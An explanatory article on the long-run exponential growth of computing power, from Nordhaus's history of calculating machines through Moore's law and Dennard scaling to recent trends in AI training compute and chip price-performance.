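# Exponential growth in computing power: whether it is unique, and what drives the computing available to AI

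## Sejnowski's claim and how exponential growth is measured

Computing power is the amount of calculation that machines can do in a given time. Since the 1940s it has grown by a large percentage in most years, through several complete changes of machinery. This growth is exponential because each year's improvement multiplies the earlier ones. Whether any other technology has grown this way for as long is a question for historians. This growth also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because the AI systems of the 2020s need enormous amounts of calculation, and cheaper calculation is an obvious possible cause of their progress.

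On 10 April 2023 Ben Dickson published an interview with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, TechTalks' *What we learned from the deep learning revolution*. Sejnowski compared the previous few years of AI to the expedition of Lewis and Clark and said that progress seemed to be accelerating. But he thought the acceleration was a natural trajectory "on top of the exponential increase in computer power", and said there was "no other technology that has grown exponentially over such a long period". Sejnowski trained as a physicist, holds the Francis Crick Chair at the Salk Institute and was the founding editor of the journal *Neural Computation*, according to UC San Diego's *Terrence ‘Terry’ Sejnowski*. In the 1980s he belonged to a small group that worked on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, when most AI researchers were writing rules by hand.

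So the uniqueness of computing came up as support for an explanation of something else. The explanation has some force, because steady exponential growth looks like acceleration when measured by yearly gains. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 40% a year gains 40 in the first year, 56 in the second and about 78 in the third, reaching about 274. If AI depends on growth of this kind, each year's advance can look more dramatic than the last without any new cause.

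### What would count as a rival

Taken literally, Sejnowski's remark means that no technology has improved exponentially for longer than computing. A slowly improving technology could easily be a counterexample. One that improved by 3% a year for two centuries would have done so for much longer than the electronic computer has, but its total gain would be about 370-fold. A technology improving by 40% a year would exceed that gain in 18 years.

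The claim could instead be about speed, meaning that no other technology has sustained such a high growth rate. That version depends on how long growth must last to count as sustained, since almost any new product grows by thousands of percent in its first year on sale. Or the claim could be about the total improvement from the beginning of the record to the end. That total depends heavily on where the record begins, because any modern machine is a huge improvement over a primitive enough predecessor.

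The most charitable version of the claim is that no other technology has grown at least as fast as computing for at least as long. This is logically the weakest version, because each of the others implies it, and a critic can refute it only by finding a technology that matches computing in both rate and duration. Sejnowski's explanation of AI also depends on this version. A technology that improves by 3% a year gains 34% in a decade, which could hardly explain a sudden run of breakthroughs, even if the growth had lasted for centuries.

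"Technology" is just as ambiguous. It can mean one kind of device, such as the vacuum tube, which improves for some decades and then reaches its limits. It can mean a function, such as calculation, which people have performed with gears, then relays, then tubes, then transistors. Or it can mean an industry, whose output may grow rapidly just because investors build more factories.

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), Koh and Magee measured progress by function. They compared the storage, transport and transformation of information with the storage, transport and transformation of energy, using data covering more than 100 years. Capability grew exponentially in both fields, with no clear levelling off and no breaks even where one device replaced another. Information technology improved by 19–37% a year and energy technology by 3–13%. By this measure, a century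 of exponential growth is not unique to computing, but information technology improved faster. Koh and Magee also found it harder to collect data and define a measure for energy, so the difference between the two ranges is more certain than their exact limits.

Any comparison of growth rates has to define both technologies equally broadly. Comparing progress across all calculating devices, from hand-cranked machines to AI chips, with progress in a single type of light bulb would unfairly favor computing.

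### From growth rates to doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Call the annual factor *g*. After *t* years the quantity has multiplied by *g* to the power *t*, and on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a multiplication, it traces a straight line. The doubling time is the value of *t* at which that power equals 2:

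doubling time = ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 3% a year means *g* = 1.03, and growth of 40% means *g* = 1.4. Growth of 400% means *g* = 5, not 4, because the original quantity is still there underneath the increase.

| Annual growth | *g* | Doubling time | After 10 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 23.4 years | 1.34 times | 10.6 times |
| 40% | 1.4 | 2.1 years | 29 times | 490 billion times |
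| 400% | 5 | 5.2 months | 9.8 million times | 8 × 10⁵⁵ times |

Eighty years is roughly the age of the electronic computer. The bottom row corresponds to the real growth of training compute, the total number of operations that go into training one AI model. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or by a factor of about 10,000 so far. Nobody should expect such a rate to hold for a human lifetime, because the resulting factor, given in the last cell of the table, exceeds the number of atoms in the Earth.

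The formula can also be used in reverse to find an average growth rate. If a quantity has multiplied by *G* over *T* years, its average annual factor is *G* to the power 1/*T*. Sejnowski said in Axios' *Behind the boom in machine learning* (2017) that computers had become a million times faster since the main neural-network conference began in the 1980s. Over 30 years, that is an average of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. But an average rate can be calculated from the two endpoints of any rising curve, including a straight line or a single jump. Showing that the growth was exponential requires checking that the rate was about the same in the years between.

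### Four quantities that pass for one

People use the name "Moore's law" for many different trends, as the engineer Mark Horowitz remarked at the Council on Foreign Relations. Four of them matter here, and they have grown at different rates for different reasons.

Strictly, Moore's law is the observation that the number of components per chip doubles about every two years. Horowitz pointed out that Gordon Moore meant the number of transistors that was cheapest to produce on one chip, so the observation involved cost from the start, but not speed.

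Speed per dollar, or price-performance, is closer to what computer users care about. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a chip's FLOP/s by its inflation-adjusted purchase price. It excludes the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings, and it uses theoretical peak speeds.

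The amount of work in a FLOP also depends on the precision of the numbers used. Chips store each number in a set number of binary digits, or bits, and arithmetic is faster with fewer bits. The Our World in Data series assumes 32 bits, while modern AI training generally uses fewer. A chip can therefore reach a higher FLOP/s just by using less precise numbers. Epoch AI corrects for this in its price series by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip doing 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores the same as one doing 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

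Calculating a growth rate for that series takes judgement. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Those two endpoints imply growth of about 40% a year, while Epoch AI fits a line through all 12 quarters and gets 49%, with a plausible range from 36% to 66%. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, so neither figure describes growth in either part of the period. The choice of price also affects the comparison between chips. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their chips look like better value than Nvidia's, whose price includes Nvidia's profit.

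The speed of the largest machine is a third quantity, and it depends on budgets as well as chips. The TOP500 list has long tracked it. In November 2026 the Chinese supercomputer LineShine led the list at 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 quintillion FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That speed was measured on a test called Linpack at double precision (64 bits). On another standard test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, LineShine reached 22 petaflops, a hundredth as much. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history.

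Records for AI data centers show faster growth. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The largest site had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled every seven months since then. By November 2026 it was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The measured growth rate of the biggest computers therefore depends heavily on whether AI data centers count as computers.

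Another measure is the total computing power of the world's AI chips, which passed 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). This stock can grow at a different rate from the yearly additions to it. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. If additions keep growing by a fixed factor, the stock's growth eventually settles at the same factor.

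A buyer whose budget doubles every year doubles the compute they buy every year, even if chips never improve. Fast growth in the biggest machine or in the world's total compute therefore doesn't prove fast technical progress. Price-performance is a better measure of that progress, despite its faults.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Nothing grows by a constant percentage for ever. Many processes follow an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential, reaches a turning point and levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why the two are so hard to tell apart while growth is still under way. The standard S-curve, the logistic, obeys the equation

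*y*′ = *k* (1 − *y*/*L*) *y*

where *y* is the quantity, *y*′ its speed of growth, *k* the initial growth rate and *L* the ceiling. When *y* is tiny beside *L*, the bracket is almost 1, and what remains is the equation of a pure exponential. At 1% of the ceiling the growth rate is 99% of *k*. At 10% of the ceiling it is still 90% of *k*. For something that begins at 40% a year, the climb from the one level to the other takes about seven years, and an observer would have to notice the rate slipping by a tenth. In a series as jumpy as the price-performance of AI chips, that slippage would vanish.

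Early data on an S-curve help to estimate its growth rate but give almost no information about its ceiling, and better data do not necessarily help. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Even endless, perfectly accurate measurements below that point would not show where the ceiling is.

Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to predict that growth will level off too early and too low. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. For example, in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues recount that others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. Oil is surely finite,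 but the forecasters could not use the curve to predict when production would peak.

The same dispute has arisen over AI. The research group METR measures the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. It found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and placed the turning point on 6 June 2025. Their curve fitted the data points much more closely than METR's exponential, but they caution that the two fits minimise different kinds of error and grant that data alone cannot rule out either shape. The known bias would produce a turning point this close to the present. Later in 2026 the longest measured task reached 12 hours, and the blogger foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential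 AI Progress*, thought this seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth. The 12-hour figure is noisy because it is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

Ge and colleagues made a more lasting contribution with a theorem about how S-curves combine. Suppose that performance is the product of several components, each with its own S-curve, and that their turning points come one after another. Performance grows exponentially at first. Each time a component levels off, the growth rate drops a step, and after the last one levels off, growth stops. The same arithmetic applies to any task performed by a succession of devices. Computing power could grow exponentially for a century even though every device reached a limit, if engineers kept finding new components to improve as the old ones leveled off.

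## Calculating machines before the microchip, 1850 to 1965

Between 1850 and 1965 people calculated first with pencil and paper, and then with gears, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Any of these changes could have started computing's exponential growth or interrupted it. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus measured the speed and cost of 253 devices, from a clerk with a pencil to the personal computers of 2006. His study is the main evidence on when the growth began.

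### From clerks to transistors

Until about 1900 people did most calculation by hand, although machines for it had existed since the seventeenth century. The first calculator to sell in quantity was the arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820. It was the size of an upright piano, and its makers had produced only about 500 by 1865. The economist William Nordhaus tried a variant and gave up after an hour without completing one addition. In the 1880s Dorr Felt and William Burroughs introduced practical machines with a key for each digit. Worldwide output of calculating devices rose from about 800 in the 1880s to 780,000 in the 1910s.

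In 1909 the Burroughs company published a test of its adding machine. A clerk earning eight dollars a week took nine minutes to write down and add a long column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with the machine. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, lists figures for individual machines. A clerk working by hand added two five-digit numbers in about 14 seconds, while the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 added two nine-digit numbers in just over three seconds. Allowing for the longer numbers and for multiplication, Nordhaus rated the machine 6.7 times as fast as the clerk, close to the sixfold difference in the company's test.

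The saving in money was smaller. The Model 9 cost $359, or about 45 weeks of that clerk's pay, and it still needed an operator. In 1996 prices, a standard unit of computing power cost $16,400 by hand and $3,620 with the machine, a 4.5-fold improvement. The machine accounted for less than a fifth of the $3,620, and nearly all the rest was the operator's time. A faster mechanism could therefore save little more while a person still had to enter every number.

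Skilled users of older tools could still compete with calculating machines. In Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five events. He averaged 75 seconds in the addition event, compared with the operator's 120.

Relay machines did not need an operator at each step. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, and a machine built from relays can read a list of instructions and carry them out in order. But a relay's metal arm takes time to move, and the Harvard Mark I of 1944 did about three additions a second. ENIAC, an electronic computer funded by the US Army, used vacuum tubes, which switch current with no moving parts, and did 5,000 additions a second in 1946. Transistors later switched current in a small piece of solid material.

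The table gives speed and calculations per dollar relative to hand calculation in 1890, worked out from the 2002 figures. The last column adjusts for inflation and includes operating costs.

| Machine | Year | Technology | Speed (hand = 1) | Price when new | Calculations per dollar (hand = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burroughs Model 9 | 1905 | Mechanical | 6.7 | $359 | 4.5 |
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | Relay | 69 | $6,500 | 12 |
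| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relay | 89 | $200,000 | 1.1 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | Vacuum tube | 40,000 | $487,000 | 250 |
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | Vacuum tube | 143,000 | $750,000 | 650 |
| IBM 704 | 1956 | Vacuum tube | 2.6 million | $2 million | 5,300 |
| Digital PDP-1 | 1960 | Transistor | 1.9 million | $110,000 | 66,000 |
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | Transistor | 950 million | $7.5 million | 630,000 |

Speed and cost per calculation changed differently. The Mark I was 89 times as fast as a clerk, but it cost so much that each calculation was barely cheaper than hand work at the wages of 1890. The PDP-1 was slower than the IBM 704 of four years earlier, yet it did 12 times as much work per dollar.

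The prices of the relay machines are weak evidence. For the Mark I, Nordhaus used one historian's figure of $200,000, but another historian gives $500,000. The price of the Z3 leaves out labor, because the German engineer Konrad Zuse built it himself. These were also single experimental machines, so comparing their construction costs with the price of a mass-produced calculator makes the calculator look better than it should. The speed figures are more reliable. Speed increased by a factor of about 450 in the two years between the Mark I and ENIAC, which is too large a jump to be explained by any plausible error in the figures.

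### One scale for pencils and processors

To compare such different devices, Nordhaus defined computing power as the number of times a device could complete a standard set of calculations in a given time. One unit is the computing power of a person who, working by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

The standard calculations had to change as machines became capable of more. For the oldest devices he used the time to do an addition, and where a machine could not multiply he assumed that its operator added repeatedly. For later ones he used a formula that the roboticist Hans Moravec had devised:

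power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The word length is the number of bits in each number the machine handles. The top line estimates how much information one operation processes, and the bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he also drew on an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which accounts for the time spent getting data in and out. For later computers, he relied on benchmark tests, in which computers run a fixed set of programs for tasks such as playing chess or recognizing images.

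Errors could build up in a chain of this kind, so Nordhaus tested it from end to end. His colleague Ray Fair had an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand, compared with 410 billion by the chained index. For simple arithmetic, the chain had accumulated little error across more than a century of machines. The test could not cover modern tasks that no clerk could attempt, and Nordhaus thought the index probably understates progress because it leaves out the value of being able to do them.

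He calculated cost as if each machine's owner were renting it. The yearly charge was 20% of the purchase price, half for interest and half for depreciation, spread over 2,000 hours of use. A $10,000 machine therefore cost a dollar an hour, plus operating costs. He divided this hourly cost by the machine's speed to get the price of a calculation. He had used the same principle in a separate study of lighting, where he priced the light itself instead of the lamps and fuel.

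Nordhaus's prices fell considerably faster than those in other studies. For the 1990s he found a logarithmic rate of decline (explained below) of about 58% a year, against 37–38% in two academic studies of personal computers. Part of the difference is that a computer's price covers much besides calculation. In late 2005 the processor in one $809 Dell sold for $218 on its own. Nordhaus also argued that the usual statistical method, which adds up the value of a computer's components, can miss gains in what the whole machine does.

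### The break in the 1940s

Nordhaus found that computing performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion from hand calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006, depending on the measure. In his detailed results, speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, calculations per dollar by 7 trillion, and the number of calculations an hour's wages could buy by 73 trillion. The last figure is the largest because wages rose about tenfold relative to other prices.

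Almost none of this growth came before the Second World War. The calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Based on a trend fitted to the prices of individual machines, the cost of calculation fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. A statistical test dated the change in trend to 1944, but the data could not distinguish that year from the years around it.

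From 1945, the cost of computing fell by an average of 45% a year. Nordhaus (2007) gave this as a logarithmic rate to avoid the distortions that ordinary percentages produce when growth is fast. In ordinary terms, calculations per dollar grew by about 57% a year and doubled roughly every 18 months. His earlier estimates are comparable with the 57% figure because they were also in ordinary terms. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) reported 55%, and the 2002 version reported close to 50%.

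| Version | Devices | Assumed depreciation | Gain in calculations per dollar since hand calculation | Dated break | Growth since the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 107 | 30% a year | 1.3 trillion | 1940 | 55% a year |
| 2002 | 187 | 20% a year | 600 billion | 1940 | About 50% a year |
| 2007 | 253 | 10% a year | 7.1 trillion | 1944 | 57% a year |

The annual growth rate is a more reliable figure than the total gain, which changed much more between versions. The total halved between the first two versions because he had revised the data, although computers had improved for another year. It then rose twelvefold, mainly because the 2007 study ran to 2006. Four more years of growth at 80% a year, his estimate for the 1990s, would multiply the total by more than ten. The annual rate barely changed across the versions, and all of them found that costs hardly fell before 1940.

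His method fits straight lines that bend at set dates, so it could make a single leap in the 1940s, such as the one from relays to tubes, look like a decade of rapid growth. But growth also continued after the leap. By the 2002 figures, calculations per dollar improved by about 49% a year from ENIAC to the PDP-1, and by 54% a year from ENIAC to the CDC 6600. Those rates exclude the arrival of electronics, and they are close to his average for the whole postwar period.

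### Kurzweil's curve and Tuomi's objections

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's chart *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* is a better-known picture of the same history. It plots calculations per second per $1,000 from about 1900. The five paradigms are electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits (chips that hold many transistors). Kurzweil argues that each took over as the one before it ran out of room for improvement. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who published an updated version in *transcending moores law* (2009), called the chart perhaps the most important in the technology business. He says the computing power that $1,000 buys has doubled every two years over the whole period, and every year in recent decades.

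Kurzweil therefore claims more than exponential growth. He thinks the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so his curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. In *SingularityisNear Appendix*, the mathematical supplement to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumes that computing power per unit of cost, *V*, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *W*. He also assumes that computers help to produce new knowledge, so that *W* grows at a speed proportional to *V*. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. He then adds a growing amount *N* that society spends on computing, so that *W* grows at a speed proportional to *N* times *V*. The percentage growth rate of *V* is then proportional to *N*, so it grows exponentially if spending does.

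The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on new knowledge never becoming harder to find. If each improvement takes more computing and money than the last, rising spending may only keep the growth rate steady.

The upward bend has some support. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examined storage, bandwidth and calculation, using Koh and Magee's measures, and found that all three improved faster than exponentially over long enough periods. It also compared several growth formulas, some of which reach infinity at a finite date, but could not determine which was right. However, a century-long series that is nearly flat until 1940 and steep afterwards will also bend upwards on a logarithmic scale, even if the growth rate was constant before 1940 and constant again after it.

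Growth did not accelerate steadily after the break either. Converted to ordinary percentages, Nordhaus's estimates are 57% a year for 1945–55, 53% for 1955–65, 44% for 1965–75, 24% for 1975–85, 110% for 1985–95 and 84% after that. The fast growth after 1985 explains why Kurzweil saw acceleration, but the growth rate fell over the first 40 years of electronic computing.

The early part of his curve also rests on poor data. The source list for a companion chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, consists largely of online chronologies, magazine articles and Moravec's collection of computer data. Nordhaus began with figures from Moravec and Kurzweil in 2001. He reported that neither man explained his numbers for the earliest machines, and that he got no useful answer when he asked about the methods. With help, he found at least partial performance data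 for 10 of the 18 earliest systems. His 2001 list contains the Harvard Mark I twice, the second time under IBM's name for it, ASCC, and the two costs per calculation differ by a factor of 2.7. Yet he concluded from this shared and unreliable data that the cost of calculation had not fallen at all before 1940.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi objected to the wider habit of finding exponential laws in computing. He argued that others had stretched Moore's law from manufacturing costs to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, well beyond Moore's own assumptions. He reviewed the evidence for each version and concluded that the common forms of the law had not held in recent decades. In a second paper, he examined Kurzweil's curve and disputed that the historical record showed accelerating growth.

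Kurzweil replied to both papers that growth can still be exponential even if its doubling time differs from the popular figure or varies from one measure to another. The failure of a particular version of Moore's law also does little to weaken his theory, because chips are only the fifth of his paradigms and he measures calculations per dollar.

Kurzweil has the stronger case on growth since the war. The rates that Nordhaus found vary a good deal, but even in the slowest decade, the number of calculations a dollar could buy grew more than eightfold. Tuomi is right about the acceleration, and his complaint about loose definitions applies to Kurzweil's early machines too. The Hollerith tabulator, the punched-card machine that processed the 1890 US census, could only count people in categories and could not subtract. Rating it in calculations per second misleadingly makes it look like a slow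 computer.

### When the run began

If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years from 1900 to 1940, it would have grown a millionfold. Kurzweil's view that the growth rate itself rises would allow for a slower start, but even doubling every six years would have produced a hundredfold gain, and the best reconstruction of the data shows far less. Computing machines also did very little of the world's work at the time. Nordhaus estimates that in 1900 they supplied about a thousandth of one clerk's computing power for each hour that Americans worked, and that they didn't supply a full clerk's worth until around the middle of the century.

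The exponential growth therefore began in the mid-1940s, with electronic switching, and is about 80 years old in 2026. Starting the record in 1850 or 1900 combines two very different periods. Calculations per dollar grew by an average of 21% a year from 1850 to 2006, but growth was far slower than that in the age of mechanical calculators and far faster in the age of electronics. When Moore described his trend in 1965, the exponential growth had already lasted about 20 years, mostly with computers that used vacuum tubes or individually made transistors, and the rate was already about 50% a year before chips replaced them.

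## Moore's law and the shrinking transistor, 1965 to 2005

Computing power was already growing exponentially before the introduction of chips, which hold transistors and other components on a single piece of silicon, but chips sustained that growth for much longer than earlier devices had. Vacuum tubes and individually made transistors were each the leading technology for less than 20 years, while engineers were still improving silicon chips after 40 years, mostly by making their parts smaller.

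### Moore's forecast of 1965

Gordon Moore ran research and development at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip. A chip with ten components costs nearly as much to make and package as a chip with five, so adding components lowers the cost per component. But one defect can ruin a whole chip, and a chip with more components is more likely to have one. Beyond a certain number of components, the cost of discarded chips outweighs the saving.

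A simple model shows where the cheapest point lies. Suppose that every chip costs *C* to make and that each component has a small chance *d* of being defective. A fraction of about e^(−*nd*) of the chips with *n* components will then work, so the cost per working component is

*C* / (*n* e^(−*nd*))

The cost per component is lowest when the number of components on a chip, *n*, equals 1/*d*, where *d* is the defect rate per component. With a defect rate of one in 50, that number is 50, which was Moore's figure for 1965. If engineers halve the defect rate, the number doubles and the lowest cost per component halves.

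Moore's law originally described growth in the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least. Moore thought this number was doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965. By those figures, a chip in 1970 would cost twice as much as one in 1965 but hold 20 times as many components.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points in an internal paper, which he then adapted for a magazine. The published graph did not name the devices. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* recounts how the museum's curator David Laws later worked out what they probably were from an old photograph and a memo. His list has a single transistor from 1959, a logic gate with 7 components from 1962, a register circuit with about 18 from 1963, a one-bit storage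 circuit with 34 from 1964, and a decimal counter with 58 from about 1965. All five came from Fairchild, and the first was not an integrated circuit.

Doubling every year from one component in 1959 gives 64 in 1965, close to the 58 in the counter. Moore forecast ten more doublings, a thousandfold increase to about 65,000 components in 1975, based on six years of one company's products.

Moore also had an engineering argument, which was stronger than the graph. Fairchild could already make a good transistor in a square two thousandths of an inch wide. At that size, 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon wafers of the time were at least an inch across. Manufacturers could therefore meet the forecast without smaller transistors if they packed components closely and made fewer defective ones. Moore thought reducing defects would take only engineering effort,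 not new science.

### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that component counts had indeed doubled about every year. This time he plotted the most complex chips on sale instead of the cheapest per component. He divided the growth since 1959 into three sources. The annual rates in the table follow from his totals.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Total gain | Average annual growth |
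|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 times | 21% |
| Finer lines | 32 times | 24% |
| Better circuit and device design | About 100 times | 33% |
| All three combined | About 65,000 times | 100% |

Moore called the third source "cleverness". Designers had learned to waste less of the chip on wiring and on the gaps that insulate components. Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other sources, but it was nearly exhausted. In the newest memory chips, the components already sat almost as close together as the printing allowed, and Moore expected at most another fourfold gain. He saw no such limit ahead for larger chips or finer lines.

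Without cleverness, the other two sources would give growth of about 50% a year, or a doubling every 21 months. Moore suggested that the rate might fall to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His reasoning is an early example of a pattern Ge and colleagues later proved for combined S-curves, in which growth drops a step whenever one component levels off. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* instead attributes the revision to the industry's shift from memory chips to processors, but Moore's paper does not give that reason.

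Revising the doubling time from one year to two reduced the predicted growth over a decade from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold.

### The 18-month version

Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and later changed the doubling time to two years. In the most popular version of Moore's law, computing speed doubles every 18 months. Semiconductor Engineering links the 18-month figure to David House, an Intel executive who was estimating chip performance, which improved both because chips had more transistors and because the transistors ran faster. The Caltech professor Carver Mead was the first to call Moore's observation a law.

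Over 40 years, doubling every 18 months produces about 100 times as much improvement as doubling every two years. The popular 18-month figure is close to the 57% annual growth that Nordhaus found in calculations per dollar since 1945. However, his average includes two decades in which most computers contained no chips, so Moore's law alone cannot explain it.

### Why smaller transistors cost less

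Manufacturers make chips with a kind of printing called photolithography. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive material and project a pattern onto it through a plate called a mask. They wash away part of the coating and etch or chemically treat the silicon underneath, then repeat the process for each layer of the circuit. Each exposure prints the whole pattern at once, so making a million small transistors takes about as many steps as making a thousand large ones.

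The cost of a chip therefore depends mainly on its area and the number of layers. If engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its previous size, each transistor takes up 0.49 of its previous area, and about twice as many fit on the same silicon. The cost per transistor roughly halves if processing the wafer costs no more than before.

Processing became more complicated, but larger wafers, more productive equipment and fewer defects offset most of the extra cost. Rieger (2019), in *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography*, estimated that from 1995 to 2000 the number of transistors per unit of area rose 2.6-fold every two years. He assumed that the cost per unit of area rose by 15% every two years. On these figures, the cost per transistor fell by more than half every two years.

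The finest spacing that can be printed depends on the wavelength of the light and the quality of the lens. Toolmakers reduced this spacing by about 20% every two years, which on its own would double the number of transistors per unit of area about every three years. Rieger found that density did double at about that pace until the mid-1990s, and that manufacturers raised component counts further by making chips larger.

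From the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, transistor density doubled every year and a half. Chip makers had been printing coarser patterns than their equipment could manage, and in this period they moved to the finest patterns it could print. Around 2000, they also began to rely on software that calculated how light would distort each pattern and altered the mask to compensate. After the early 2000s, density doubled roughly every two years. The number of transistors per chip grew at a fairly steady rate throughout, even though the contribution from shrinking them changed twice.

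### Dennard scaling

Cheaper transistors are less useful if they overheat when packed together. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking transistors without this problem. They also made and tested transistors with channels one micrometer long, whereas the lines on Moore's most advanced chip of 1975 were five micrometers wide. Dennard (1981) recalled that the work began in 1970, when IBM formed a small group to take advantage of expected improvements in printing. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists an earlier technical report on scaling, from 1962.

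The rules apply to the MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips. Current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel. An electrode called the gate sits above the channel, on a thin insulating layer, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. To shrink the transistor by a factor *k*, engineers divide all its dimensions by *k*, including the thickness of the insulator. They also divide the voltage by *k* and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by *k*. Because voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same.

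The consequences follow in order:

1. The current *I* is proportional to the channel's width divided by its length, times the square of the voltage *V*, divided by the insulator's thickness. Width divided by length does not change. The squared voltage falls by *k*² and the thickness by *k*, so the current falls by *k*.
2. The capacitance *C* is the charge needed per volt to switch the transistor. It is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness, so it also falls by *k*.
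3. The delay is the time that the current needs to move this charge, or *CV*/*I*. All three quantities fall by *k*, so the delay falls by *k*.
4. The power per transistor is *VI*, which falls by *k*².
5. Each transistor occupies 1/*k*² of its previous area, so *k*² times as many fit in the same space.
6. The power per unit of area is the power per transistor times the number of transistors. One falls by *k*² and the other rises by *k*², so it stays the same.

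A typical generation of chips had *k* = 1.4, which is the same as shrinking lengths to about 0.7.

| Quantity | Change | When *k* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1/*k* | 0.71 |
| Delay | 1/*k* | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/*k*² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit of area | *k*² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

A chip of the same size would thus have about twice as many transistors, each able to switch 1.4 times as fast, without producing more heat. It could do *k*³, or 2.7 times, as much switching per second. If engineers made this improvement every two years, switching capacity would double about every 16 months, while the number of transistors would double every 24. Dennard scaling explains how performance could grow faster than the number of transistors, as House had assumed.

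### A rule that held for about a decade

Manufacturers often ignored the rule about voltage. According to Rieger, the standard voltage was still 5 volts before 1990. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to *CV*², so at constant voltage it falls only by a factor of *k*. If the transistor also switches *k* times as often, its power stays the same, and fitting twice as many transistors into the same area doubles the heat. This was tolerable for years because early chips produced so little heat.

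From the early 1990s to the early 2000s, manufacturers followed the rule much more closely. The voltage fell to just under 1 volt, which alone cut the energy per switch about 25-fold. But heat per unit of area kept rising, partly because designers increased clock speeds faster than the rule allowed. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second, and in the late 1990s it rose 1.8-fold every two years. In the mid-2000s the hottest chips reached about 100 watts per square centimeter, compared with about 70 at the surface of a light bulb's filament. By then manufacturers could hardly reduce the voltage further, because the transistors leaked too much current when they were supposed to be off.

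Transistor counts had been doubling for about two decades before manufacturers seriously reduced the voltage, and they went on doubling after the reductions had almost stopped. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling because chips with ever more transistors would have melted. Heat limits how many transistors can switch at full speed at once, so it limits performance more than it limits the number of transistors.

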